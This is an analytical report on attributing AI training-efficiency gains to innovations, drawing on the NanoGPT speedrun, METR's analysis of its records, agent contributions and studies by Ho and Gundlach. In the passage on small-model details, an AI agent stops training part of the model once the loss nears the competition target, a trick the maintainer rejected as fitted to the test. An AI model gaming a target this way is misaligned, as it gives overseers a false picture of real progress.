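Epoch AI suggests that reasoning may have been a larger advance than the Transformer on these tests. That comparison is shaky because estimates for the Transformer usually measure prediction error on ordinary text. Reasoning also brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, and only small gains in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI's estimate also depends on guesses about which models OpenAI and Anthropic started from.

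### Later gains and unpublished recipes

For later models, developers have disclosed more about the amount of training than about the methods. Khatri and colleagues cite announcements by OpenAI and xAI suggesting that o3 used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1, with a similar jump from Grok-3 to Grok-4. OpenAI announced o3 only three months after o1, so rapid scaling probably explains part of its improvement. But neither announcement shows what the same compute would have achieved with the old data and methods.

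Developers of open models have published more of their training methods. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists GRPO, simple rules for scoring answers, and a four-stage training process. The model first imitates examples of reasoning, then learns from problems with checkable answers, then imitates its own best answers, and finally learns from a wider range of tasks. Such lists show what developers used, but not how much each part contributed.

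Copying a published method can also take a lot of engineering. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* compares reinforcement learning to mixture-of-experts models, whose open versions still lagged far behind the leading laboratories' code. It attributes the lag to difficult engineering and expensive experiments, though it describes reinforcement learning as somewhat easier to approach.

Epoch AI finds too little public data on the compute used after initial training to estimate how fast that compute is growing. This secrecy about training biases credit towards groups that publish. For example, GRPO gets much of the attention because anyone can read how it works, while OpenAI never published the algorithm that trained o1.

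## The NanoGPT speedrun, a public record of small improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open competition to train a small language model in the least time, and every record is public, unlike the recipe for o1. Contributors must train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on one machine with eight H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They started from a program by Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes in May 2024. Anyone who beats the current record submits the new code with a description of the changes, and the next contributor builds on it.

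Every successful change therefore has an author, a date and a measured gain. Contributors don't have to report failed attempts, so the record history doesn't show how much searching the improvements took.

### Where the 31x speedup came from

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. In April 2026 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the records by the origin of their main idea:

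| Origin | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported: applied directly from a paper or software library | FlashAttention 3 | 6.7x |
| Adapted: existing work with significant changes | Skip connections arranged as in U-Net, an image network | 3.0x |
| Invented: the core idea began in the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6x |

On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for a little over half of the speedup, adapted ideas for almost a third and invented ideas for about a seventh. About 20 of the 77 records were inventions, and the rest borrowed their main idea. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later 57.

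By January 2025, contributors had cut the training time to about 3 minutes, a 15x speedup, mostly by adding techniques that researchers had developed since GPT-2. Over the next 14 months, they sped up training by only another factor of two.

METR also graded how non-obvious each idea was. Shallow changes, such as upgrading a library or tuning a setting, and moderate ones together gave about a 21x speedup. Deeper changes contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. One record cut the time by 30% mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool that was sophisticated but simple to use.

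These classes depend on judgement, and METR's researcher assigned them with help from an AI coding tool. For example, Bigram Hash Embedding gives the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens. METR counts it as an invention, although it combines an idea from 2017 with others from DeepSeek.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account by one leading contributor, lists 16 changes from the second half of 2025. Six are engineering changes, such as fetching data earlier, and the other ten change the model or its training. Only three of the descriptions cite papers. The writer, who had no job in AI and had studied language models in spare time for about six months, made most of the improvements and credits five other people or teams with parts of the work.

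The writer also estimated how many seconds each change saved. The estimates add up to 28 seconds, including 9 from engineering, but the record fell by about 35 seconds. The estimates are rough, and the changes may also have saved more time together than they would have separately.

### One record's share

The first improvement on Karpathy's program took the time from 45 minutes to 31.4. That is 13.6 of the 43.6 minutes that all contributors saved, or 31%. But counting minutes favours early contributors, because they had more minutes left to save. A change that cuts training time by 30% saves 13.5 minutes from a 45-minute run and 36 seconds from a two-minute one. Logarithms treat the two equally:

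ln(45/31.4) / ln(45/1.43) = 0.36/3.45 = 10.4%

This is credit by date, so it would be different if the contributors had made the same improvements in a different order. Taking logarithms corrects for later improvements being made to shorter runs, but not for interactions between improvements. For example, Polar Express, a later addition, performs one step of Muon more accurately, so it is useless without Muon. Credit by date gives this gain only to Polar Express, while credit by removal also counts it towards Muon, because removing Muon would remove the gain too.

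A Shapley division could in principle determine each improvement's share of the credit, but 76 improvements have about 7.6 × 10²² combinations, and many of them would not run. It is more practical to build a few alternative recipes from the same components. In *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, flukeskywalker has begun to rearrange the speedrun's components in this way to get stronger plain baselines.

### Muon's route into large models

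The third entry in the record history introduced Muon, the work of a group led by Keller Jordan, who started the competition. Muon evens out each matrix of corrections in two steps. It scales the matrix so that no direction has a strength above 1, then repeats a short calculation called a Newton–Schulz iteration. In one version, which appears in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, each round replaces a strength x with

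2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

A direction with strength 0.3 rises to 0.56, then 0.88, then 1.00 over three rounds, while one with strength 0.9 reaches 1.00 in a single round. Both end up with about the same weight in the correction, even though the second started three times as strong.

METR classifies Muon as a breakthrough. Since shallow and moderate changes gave about 21x of the 31x, Muon's direct gain in the speedrun was at most about 1.5x. It had much wider influence outside the competition, where developers used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, models thousands of times larger than the speedrun's. Retests have given different estimates of how much it saves in large models.

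Muon is the speedrun's best case for crediting a single contribution, because other groups could copy it from public code and found it worth using, though it built on older optimizers such as Shampoo. The speedrun was also a fairer test than those in many optimizer papers, since a new method has to beat code that other people have already tuned rather than a poorly tuned baseline.

Karpathy later took ideas from the speedrun, including Muon, into nanochat, his open project for training a small chatbot from scratch. A copy of nanochat's leaderboard on Mintlify shows the training time falling from 3.04 to 2.76 hours over a week in early 2026. The listed changes are a larger model trained on relatively less data, less precise numbers and bigger batches. Speedrun contributors had already used less precise numbers in the model's last layer, but the leaderboard lists no source for Karpathy's use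 of the idea.

### Comparison with earlier progress

Much of the 31x speedup in less than two years was catching up, which is why it looks much faster than progress in the field as a whole. METR cites two analyses, one by Parker Whitfill and one by Hans Gundlach, that start from the original GPT-2 of 2019. Both find that the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Their totals differ because Whitfill estimates the reduction in training time on fixed hardware (707x), while Gundlach estimates the reduction in cost (75x).

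This rate is well below the 2.83x a year that Gundlach and colleagues cite for language models generally. One reason is that speedrun contributors can't change the data or make the model bigger, which are two important sources of gains.

The speedrun's rate is close to the 1.58x a year that the group's experiments imply for small models between 2012 and 2023. The agreement is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the years both estimates cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85x and the speedrun's rate implies 6.77x. Some speedrun gains may work only in this competition, or the experiments may have missed some innovations.

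### What a 1% improvement costs

In July 2026 METR estimated how much human work recent records had taken. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every submission, which gave 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates for the six known records were too low, so METR multiplied the model's figures by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

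At that price, halving the training time would take about 69 successive improvements of 1% and cost about $170,000. METR found that the cost per 1% stayed roughly constant as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, though it doubts this would hold over a wider range. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 1% gain that carried over to the largest models would save the field at most a day and a half.

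The final code is a poor guide to the effort behind it. One contributor spent 40 hours reading about batch sizes and experimenting before submitting a small change, which the language model estimated at about 7 hours' work. The inventor of Paired Head Attention tried about 30 ideas over three days, and it was the only one that worked. It cut the time by 3.1%.

An invented change took about eight times as much work per 1% improvement as an imported one. But METR counted only the speedrun contributor's hours, so part of the difference is uncounted work by the researchers who wrote the original paper or library.

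The number of records someone holds is also a poor measure of credit. The two contributors METR interviewed had set 25 of the 82 records by April 2026 but accounted for only 12% of the speedup, since most of the large gains had come earlier. Ten of the 38 contributors accounted for 90% of the speedup.

Both interviewees had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Weitzman's claim that processing ideas is the limit therefore needs care here. Testing an idea takes little compute when a run lasts minutes, but contributors still spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

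### Agents join the competition

AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own, were at first bad at reproducing these records. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next, for 19 records. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The best result with hints was 46%.

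OpenAI's o3-mini recovered 40% to 43% of the speedup when the hint was pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, but only 12% to 25% when it was a summary written like a short paper. This fits the claim that papers leave out know-how, although a human expert might get more from a paper than o3-mini did.

The agents also struggled to build on their own work. When o3-mini started from its own version of each record, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. The human contributors avoided this problem because each could start from code that already worked.

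AI agents have since become useful contributors. Between late 2025 and early 2026, four official records credited an agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the ideas in these records as deep, but one agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a fault that people had missed for months.

METR then ran its own agents on the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 on each. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, improved the time by about 1.5%. The competition's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for roughly 60% of that gain, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The company Recursive has reported a larger improvement. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, its system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or 2.8%. At METR's rate, that would be worth about $7,000 of human labour.

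Another track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of minutes, and contributors can change only the optimizer, its schedules, the parameters' starting values and some related settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs on this track over two weeks in spring 2026. The Claude agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

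The agents achieved this 2% improvement by combining known methods. The winning recipe included Contra-Muon, which a contributor called nilin had published, and parts of SOAP, another existing optimizer. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline. They also tended to add parts without checking whether the old ones still helped. Removing harmful parts and retuning the rest improved the Claude agent's result by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead.

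### Who gets credit for a combination?

If credit is assigned by date, the agent gets the whole improvement from 2,990 to 2,930 steps, but if it is assigned by removal, everyone involved has a claim. The agent would probably have had nothing to combine without the human methods, as the failed search for new ideas suggests, and the record would have stayed at 2,990 without the agent until somebody else improved it. Prime Intellect's staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Claude found Contra-Muon only after they restarted it, which led it to fetch the latest public submissions.

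The same difficulty arises with human contributors. They borrowed the main idea for about three-quarters of the records that METR classified, and they still get credit for finding a version that worked. An agent's combination deserves credit on the same terms, though some of that credit belongs to the people who built the agent and paid for thousands of runs.

In August 2026 Prime Intellect reported a test in which 18 models made 153 runs without internet access. The best model, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726. By then a contributor had claimed a record of 2,600, so Fable had achieved 82% of the claimed reduction. Agents could therefore make progress without reading the competition's latest submissions, though they had learned from earlier research during training. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. The agents also knew from their instructions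 that a better method existed, and knowing this gives a researcher a reason to keep looking, as with o1.

Almost every model found the same winning ideas. This looks like multiple discovery on a large scale and suggests that many of the ideas would have appeared soon without their first authors. But the models had probably trained on many of the same papers, so their discoveries weren't independent.

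The best runs also contain some of the clearest interactions between changes in the competition. Fable tested pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but improved it together. Crediting each change by the effect of adding it alone would give both negative credit. Another model, Kimi K3, removed two parts that had produced an earlier record, because a new normalisation had made them useless. Those parts would get credit if it were assigned by date, but none if it were assigned by the effect of removing them.

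### One small model and a fixed target

Some speedrun improvements depend on details that matter little elsewhere. For example, contributors noticed that training ran faster with 56 or 72 parameters of a certain kind than with 64, probably because of how the GPUs read memory. One of METR's agents stopped training part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer rejected this as too closely fitted to the competition, but smaller adjustments like it are harder to spot.

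Other improvements carry over to somewhat larger models. The speedrun has a second track for a model with 350 million parameters, and most of the progress on that track came from adopting improvements from the smaller model's track. The combined changes also helped about as much at 1.5 billion parameters as at 124 million. Leading models are still far larger, and none of the changes clearly becomes more valuable with scale.

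The rules partly explain the absence of scale-dependent gains. A change sets a record only if it helps immediately in a tiny model, so contributors get no reward for one that starts to help at a thousand times the compute. The Chinchilla correction could not have set a record, because the rules fix the model's size. Even if they had allowed it, the correction would have made almost no difference (about 1.0x) at the scale of Karpathy's original run, which used only about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

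## Dividing the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023 among innovations

The speedrun has a record of each gain's date, author and measured size. Nobody kept such a record for the language models trained between 2012 and 2023, so researchers have had to reconstruct it. Ho and colleagues estimated the total gain in training efficiency from published test results. Gundlach and colleagues then rebuilt some of the period's innovations, measured their effects and compared the sum with that total.

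### A 22,000x gain inferred from published results

Ho and colleagues collected over 400 language models with scores on three standard text collections. They could use the roughly 230 whose loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training text were known. Slightly more than half of these were recurrent networks or other non-Transformer designs.

They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text, and that both extras grow at a steady rate. In slightly simplified notation, their scaling law is

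L = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

where t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b measure how quickly new methods shrink the two parts of the loss. They left out the irreducible loss E because their data gave a poor estimate of it.

After t years, a given amount of text is as effective as e^(bt/β) times as much text under the old methods, and a given number of parameters is as effective as e^(at/α) times as many. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so the gain in compute is the product of these two factors. For example, if the effectiveness of parameters doubled every 24 months and that of text every 12 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months.

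Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting models they had left out of the fit. It gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 produces the 22,000x figure.

The researchers' data do not directly show a gain of even 10,000x. They call the extrapolation naive and warn that it does not account for model size, since some older techniques may stop helping in large models and some newer ones may do little in small models.

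The share of progress attributed to methods depends on which measure of progress is divided. Compute budgets grew about a millionfold from 2012 to 2023, so methods account for 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the fall in prediction error from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and attributed 81% of it to larger models and datasets and 19% to better methods.

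To estimate the Transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues included in their equation a constant that lowers a Transformer's loss by the same proportion at every scale. The fitted reduction was 4.6%, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2x, with an interval from 3.3x to 45.7x. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 20% of the 22,000x total gain, which they describe in a summary as almost two years of progress. The form of the equation allows the estimate to vary only slightly with scale, from 6.6x at 10²² FLOP to 7.2x at 10²⁵ FLOP.

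Gundlach and colleagues mistakenly attribute a much higher estimate, about 60x, to Ho's group. The number in Ho's paper is a 61x saving that Hernandez and Brown had found for a Transformer over a 2014 translation system.

### Selection bias in the estimate

The formula assumes that all developers in the same year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can badly distort the result, because developers choose how much text and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are.

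His example is a race between Anthropic and xAI. Suppose Anthropic has better methods and can release the leading model after training on a modest amount of text. If it only wants to lead, it has no reason to use more. A researcher who compares the two companies then sees good results from little text and concludes that text hardly matters. But datasets grew over the years, and models improved. Because the fit attributes too little of that improvement to text, it attributes too much to the passage of time, which stands for better methods.

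The bias can also go the other way. If the developers with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the fit attributes too much of the progress to dataset size and too little to methods. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho's collection and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. He warns that these numbers depend on how much he let methods vary between developers.

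The published estimate of the rate of progress in the use of text may be too high. That rate is b/β, so underestimating β inflates it. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, while experiments that held methods fixed gave about 0.37. Taken at face value, this difference means the published rate is about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways, and Ho's group attributes the discrepancy to the scale of the models in its collection.

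If the growth rate were overstated ninefold for parameters as well as text, the 22,000x total would shrink to its ninth root, or about 3x. That is too low, because Gundlach's experiments found a 7.9x gain from a plain LSTM to a modern Transformer even in tiny models. The 22,000x figure still seems likely to be biased upward, but nobody knows by how much.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports Whitfill's premise that developers differ. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability varies by up to 61x between developers, while the improvements they all shared raised efficiency by 7.5x. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is an extreme and the second is a common trend. Still, such large differences between developers are hard to reconcile with a formula that assumes they all have the same methods.

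Epoch AI's newsletter, written by one of the researchers behind the 22,000x figure, calls Whitfill's note potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". It also uses updated data to give a wider interval for the original estimate, of 1.5x to 64x a year. Over nine and a half years, that compounds to between about 50x and more than 10¹⁷x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from scores on many benchmarks, could not analyse whether the gains depended on scale because it had too few suitable models.

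Whitfill recommends experiments in which the researcher, and not the developer, decides which method gets how much compute.

### The components, measured one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, reverted one component at a time, and tried at least three learning rates for each version. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. A language model with that loss is very poor, with about as much uncertainty about the next token as if 200 tokens were equally likely.

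| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| SGD to AdamW | 1.67x |
| Sine-wave position encodings to rotary ones | 1.44x |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Layer normalisation to RMSNorm | 1.09x |
| Older learning-rate schedules to the cosine schedule | under 1.05x |
| Adam to AdamW | about 1x |

No component improved efficiency by as much as 2x. The largest gain came from moving the normalisation step, a change so widely adopted that Narang's group had already treated it as part of the unmodified Transformer.

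The papers that introduced such methods usually reported larger gains than later comparisons or these experiments did. Results from independent tests also differ. For rotary encodings, which mark a token's position by rotating its queries and keys, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found a gain of 1.7x, and another group found 1.1x to 1.3x. Gundlach's group expects the gain to depend on text length, and the texts it used were only 128 tokens long.

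For two innovations, Gundlach and colleagues relied on other people's results. They assumed a gain of 2x for mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks and is hard to test in a tiny model. For tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, they cited a finding that a poor tokenizer adds 68% to the cost of training, but they left this out of their totals because historical comparisons are scarce. The totals also exclude any gain from Adam, because the baseline LSTM was itself trained with AdamW.

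### Reverting four components together

The "retro" Transformer from the scaling experiment had four old components: the original normalisation, sine-wave encodings, GeLU and an older learning-rate schedule. If their separate effects multiplied, this model would have needed 3.55x as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33x as much.

Gundlach and colleagues call this "sub-multiplicative", but they measured each component's effect by removing that component, which counts shared benefits more than once. The excess therefore suggests that the modern components depend on one another.

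Moving the normalisation step back to its old position reduces efficiency by a factor of 1.87, which is more than reverting all four components together. This suggests a surprisingly strong dependence among the components. In a Transformer with the old normalisation, the other modern components would together reduce efficiency, even though each of them improves it in the finished recipe.

That conclusion may be too neat, because the 1.33x comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing single training curves gives an efficiency loss of 2.7x for the same four reversions. The multiplied figure then exceeds the combined loss by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.7, and the old normalisation no longer looks worse than the complete retro model. The separate tests also used 20 tokens per parameter, while the scaling runs used 40. Both the fitted curves and the single training curves indicate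 that the components interact, but the strength of the interaction is uncertain by a factor of about two.

The group's experiments do not include adding the modern components to the retro Transformer one at a time. A Shapley division would require tests of all 16 combinations of the four components, and the group tested only a few.

The group kept the joint gain of 1.33x and reduced the logarithm of each component's credit by the same proportion. This gives the normalisation change about 1.17x, rotary encodings 1.09x, SwiGLU 1.04x and the schedule 1.01x. These credits multiply to the joint gain, but no experiment measured them individually.

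### From small experiments to 3,360x

To compare their results with the 22,000x, Gundlach and colleagues had to extend them to the budgets of 2023, for which they use 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The fitted curve for the retro Transformer is

loss = 1.9 + 74.9 / C^0.089

At that budget it gives a loss of 2.71. The LSTM curve reaches that loss only at about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1,400 times as much compute. The group's figures imply about 1,300 times, and rounding explains the difference.

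They then assumed that developers had first split their compute by Kaplan's rule, which at this budget takes 3.7 times as much compute as Chinchilla's rule to reach the same performance. They therefore divided the Transformer's gain by 3.7, leaving 352x for the Transformer as developers would have used it, and credited the 3.7x to the Chinchilla correction. The remaining 2.6x is roughly the 1.33x for the four later components multiplied by the assumed 2x for mixture of experts.

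| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with compute split by Kaplan's rule | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7x | 16% |
| Later components and mixture of experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The Transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or about 72%. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two changes whose value grew strongly with compute, together account for 88% of the gain.

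The Chinchilla correction does not increase the total because of how the group calculated it, so any gain credited to the correction is taken from the Transformer's. With the constants from Besiroglu's refit, the correction is 2.4x at this budget, and the Transformer's gain rises to about 540x.

The estimate extrapolates far beyond the largest LSTM, which used about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 budget is five orders of magnitude larger than that, and a hypothetical LSTM that matches a Transformer at that budget would need more than eight orders of magnitude more compute than the largest LSTM. To test how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value. The total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they kept the curves' coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million.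 They prefer the narrower range because the other method also changes the predicted losses at scales where they had measurements.

The shares vary much less than the total gain. If the 2.6x stays fixed, the two scale-dependent changes account for about 85% of a 485x gain and 91% of a 35,860x gain. A better baseline could change the shares more than the choice of curve does, because the LSTM had no attention and had received far less tuning.

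An earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930x, and the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still does. The total halved between versions, while the share attributed to scale-dependent changes stayed nearly the same.

Ho's total of 22,000x starts in 2014, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as covering 2012 to 2023, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. At a halving time of eight months, the eleven years from 2012 give about 93,000x, which raises the unexplained factor to 28.

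### The same models, different rates of progress

The 63% a year by which Transformers seem to pull ahead of LSTMs as budgets grow is only one of several possible rates. Gundlach and colleagues compare one series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, trained with more and more compute but no new methods, with three baselines:

| Baseline | Apparent yearly progress |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 63% |
| Transformer with compute split by Kaplan's rule, near 10²³ FLOP | about 100% |
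| Ordinary Transformer with a good split | none |

The middle figure follows from their formula for the Chinchilla gain if compute grows about fourfold a year. Every model in the series has the same 2x advantage over the ordinary Transformer, so efficiency shows no improvement when measured against it. All of these rates are valid, and each is based on how much compute a particular old method would have needed.

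This weakens Ho and colleagues' argument against the view that the Transformer was a pivotal invention and later advances mattered less. They noted that the measured rate of progress did not clearly fall after 2018. But if the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute, progress measured against those networks continues for years after the last new idea. Their data cannot rule this out, because versions of the formula with changing exponents fitted almost as well as the one they chose.

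### A few large innovations or many small ones?

Two studies of nearly the same period attribute 20% and 72% of the gain to the Transformer. The higher figure fits the view that a few large inventions account for most progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes that view, counting the Transformer and "another maybe 10×" from other changes to the learning algorithm since 2018. However, it relies largely on Gundlach's work, so it isn't independent support.

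Research on innovation in general suggests instead that most of the value in most fields comes from many small innovations, and that giant ones such as nuclear weapons are exceptions. There is no obvious reason for AI to differ, and one spectacular success is weak evidence that it does.

Citations offer a rough test of whether some fields have unusually large advances. When each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the distribution has nearly the same shape in most disciplines. A field with larger advances should stand out if those advances attract proportionally more citations. But researchers may simply cite the best work in their field most, in which case the top paper in a stagnant field will look like the top paper in a revolutionary one.

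Selection bias is a separate concern. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* found that many of the most salient innovations, including the Transformer and mixture of experts, depended on compute. But these innovations are famous because their gains were large. Large gains are easier to notice, so researchers probably find them earlier and on smaller computers than typical gains. A list of famous advances therefore cannot show how much ordinary ones contributed.

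Gundlach's study is less exposed to this problem because its results can be compared with an outside total. Any small innovations it left out should show up in the unexplained part. Twenty independent improvements of 10% each would fill a gap of 6.5x, and 35 would fill a gap of 28x. This is plausible, since Barnett counted 36 innovations in just two leading models. If small innovations filled the whole gap, the Transformer's share would fall from 72% to 59% of the 22,000x, or 51% of the 93,000x. It would still be the largest single item, but about half of the progress would have come from elsewhere. Better training data, which the experiments did not test, could also explain the gap, or an error in Ho's total could mean that there is no gap.

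Mixture of experts could also take a larger share. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that estimates a 7x gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20x at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain rises with compute. Replacing the assumed 2x with 7x would raise Gundlach's total to about 11,800x and lower the Transformer's share to 63%.

The two sides also count innovations differently. Gundlach's table lists the step from LSTM to Transformer as one item, but that step combines the inventions of the 2017 paper with several older ones, some of which might have looked minor on their own. Similarly, many of the improvements behind the first atomic bomb added nothing to its explosive yield until they were combined. A large jump in results can therefore come from many small inventions.

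### Why concentrated gains can depend on compute

Gundlach's results suggest that the gains came from both one major design and growing compute budgets. In tiny models, the retro Transformer was about 5.9x as efficient as the LSTM, already the largest improvement in the study. At the 2023 compute budget, the same comparison gives about 1,300x, and the additional factor of about 220 comes from the larger budget.

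Forethought, a research organisation, makes a similar comparison with figures from the first version of the study. Between 2017 and 2025, measured efficiency rose 21,400x as training compute grew. If nobody had trained a model with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155x. Most of that smaller gain would still have come from the Transformer.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference in two formulas, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. In the usual one, capability is A × T, so a tenfold improvement in methods multiplies capability by ten at any scale. In an extreme alternative, capability is min(A, T) × T. With T = 10, raising A from 10 to 100 leaves capability at 100. With T = 100, the same improvement raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. The paper says that Gundlach's results show "conclusively" that the usual formula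 is wrong. That is fair for the small models in the experiments, where the Transformer's advantage visibly grew, but the size of the effect at the frontier is an extrapolation.

The Transformer's gain depends on compute, and this also affects how long the field could have gone without it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 352x gain saves at most about two and a half years. Forethought argues that larger compute budgets would have helped someone else find the design, because even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale.

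## Training data against model recipes, 2019 to 2025

Gundlach's group trained all its models on the same web text, so better data could not explain any of the gains it measured. Speedrun contributors can't change the data either. Erdil and Besiroglu attributed some of the progress in image recognition to data, but they counted only the number of training images. Under their formula, a better choice of images would have counted as better algorithms. These studies therefore credit the work of choosing and cleaning data to techniques, or leave it out.

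### The argument that most progress is data progress

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the best case for data comes from Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that most "algorithmic progress" is really data progress. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages, but they now use heavily filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on it. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

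The argument also relies on a comparison between two families of open models. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Some of that lead came from quantity, because Qwen3 trained on much more text. Its training data also included many machine-written mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Llama 2 may well be better at answering questions about obscure web forums, but the benchmarks don't test this.

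Epoch AI finds the argument strongest for distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, although DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT.

Epoch AI is still not convinced that data explains the whole trend, because some studies found very fast progress even when they tried to exclude distilled models and machine-written data. But it thinks data explains recent progress better than scale-dependent techniques do, since models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

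### Seven recipes and seven datasets

A direct test is to train old and new recipes on both old and new data with equal compute, which two researchers did in September 2026. They chose one open recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, which has a newer optimizer schedule, rotary position encodings, SwiGLU and better-placed normalisation. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose builders trained a classifier to predict which web pages would improve a model.

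The experiments used five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with several model sizes at each budget to find the best split between parameters and text. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, the same text length and the same batch size, and the learning rate was tuned for most recipes. Comparing the models' losses on one collection would have been unfair because they had learned from different text, so the comparison used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

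They then calculated compute-equivalent gains from the scores. These are the results at the largest budget, with the joint total calculated from its yearly rate:

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both | about 15x | 1.57x |

Changes in data gave more than three times the gain of changes in recipes, but newer datasets and recipes were not always better. The Pile, which has 22 sources including patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and a programming test might have reversed the result. The GPT-NeoX recipe also scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, but it had a lower loss on one of the web datasets, so noise in the benchmarks may explain its lower score.

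### Do recipes and data need each other?

If a new recipe helped only with new data, nobody could credit either one separately. To check for this, the researchers trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a simple formula:

score = average + recipe effect + dataset effect

Under this formula, a recipe worth 2 points and a dataset worth 5 are always worth 7 together. The formula accounted for 88% of the variance (a measure of spread) in the 49 scores. The other 12% contains both interactions and random noise, which the researchers could not separate because they trained each combination only once.

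The result is good evidence against an extreme interaction, such as a recipe that is useless without a particular dataset, but weaker evidence against a moderate one. The hypothetical techniques A and B from the start of this report gave 1.2x and 1.5x alone but 3x together, so a factor of 1.67 appears only when both are present. The same kind of formula, fitted to the logarithms of the four possible gains, still accounts for 91% of the variance.

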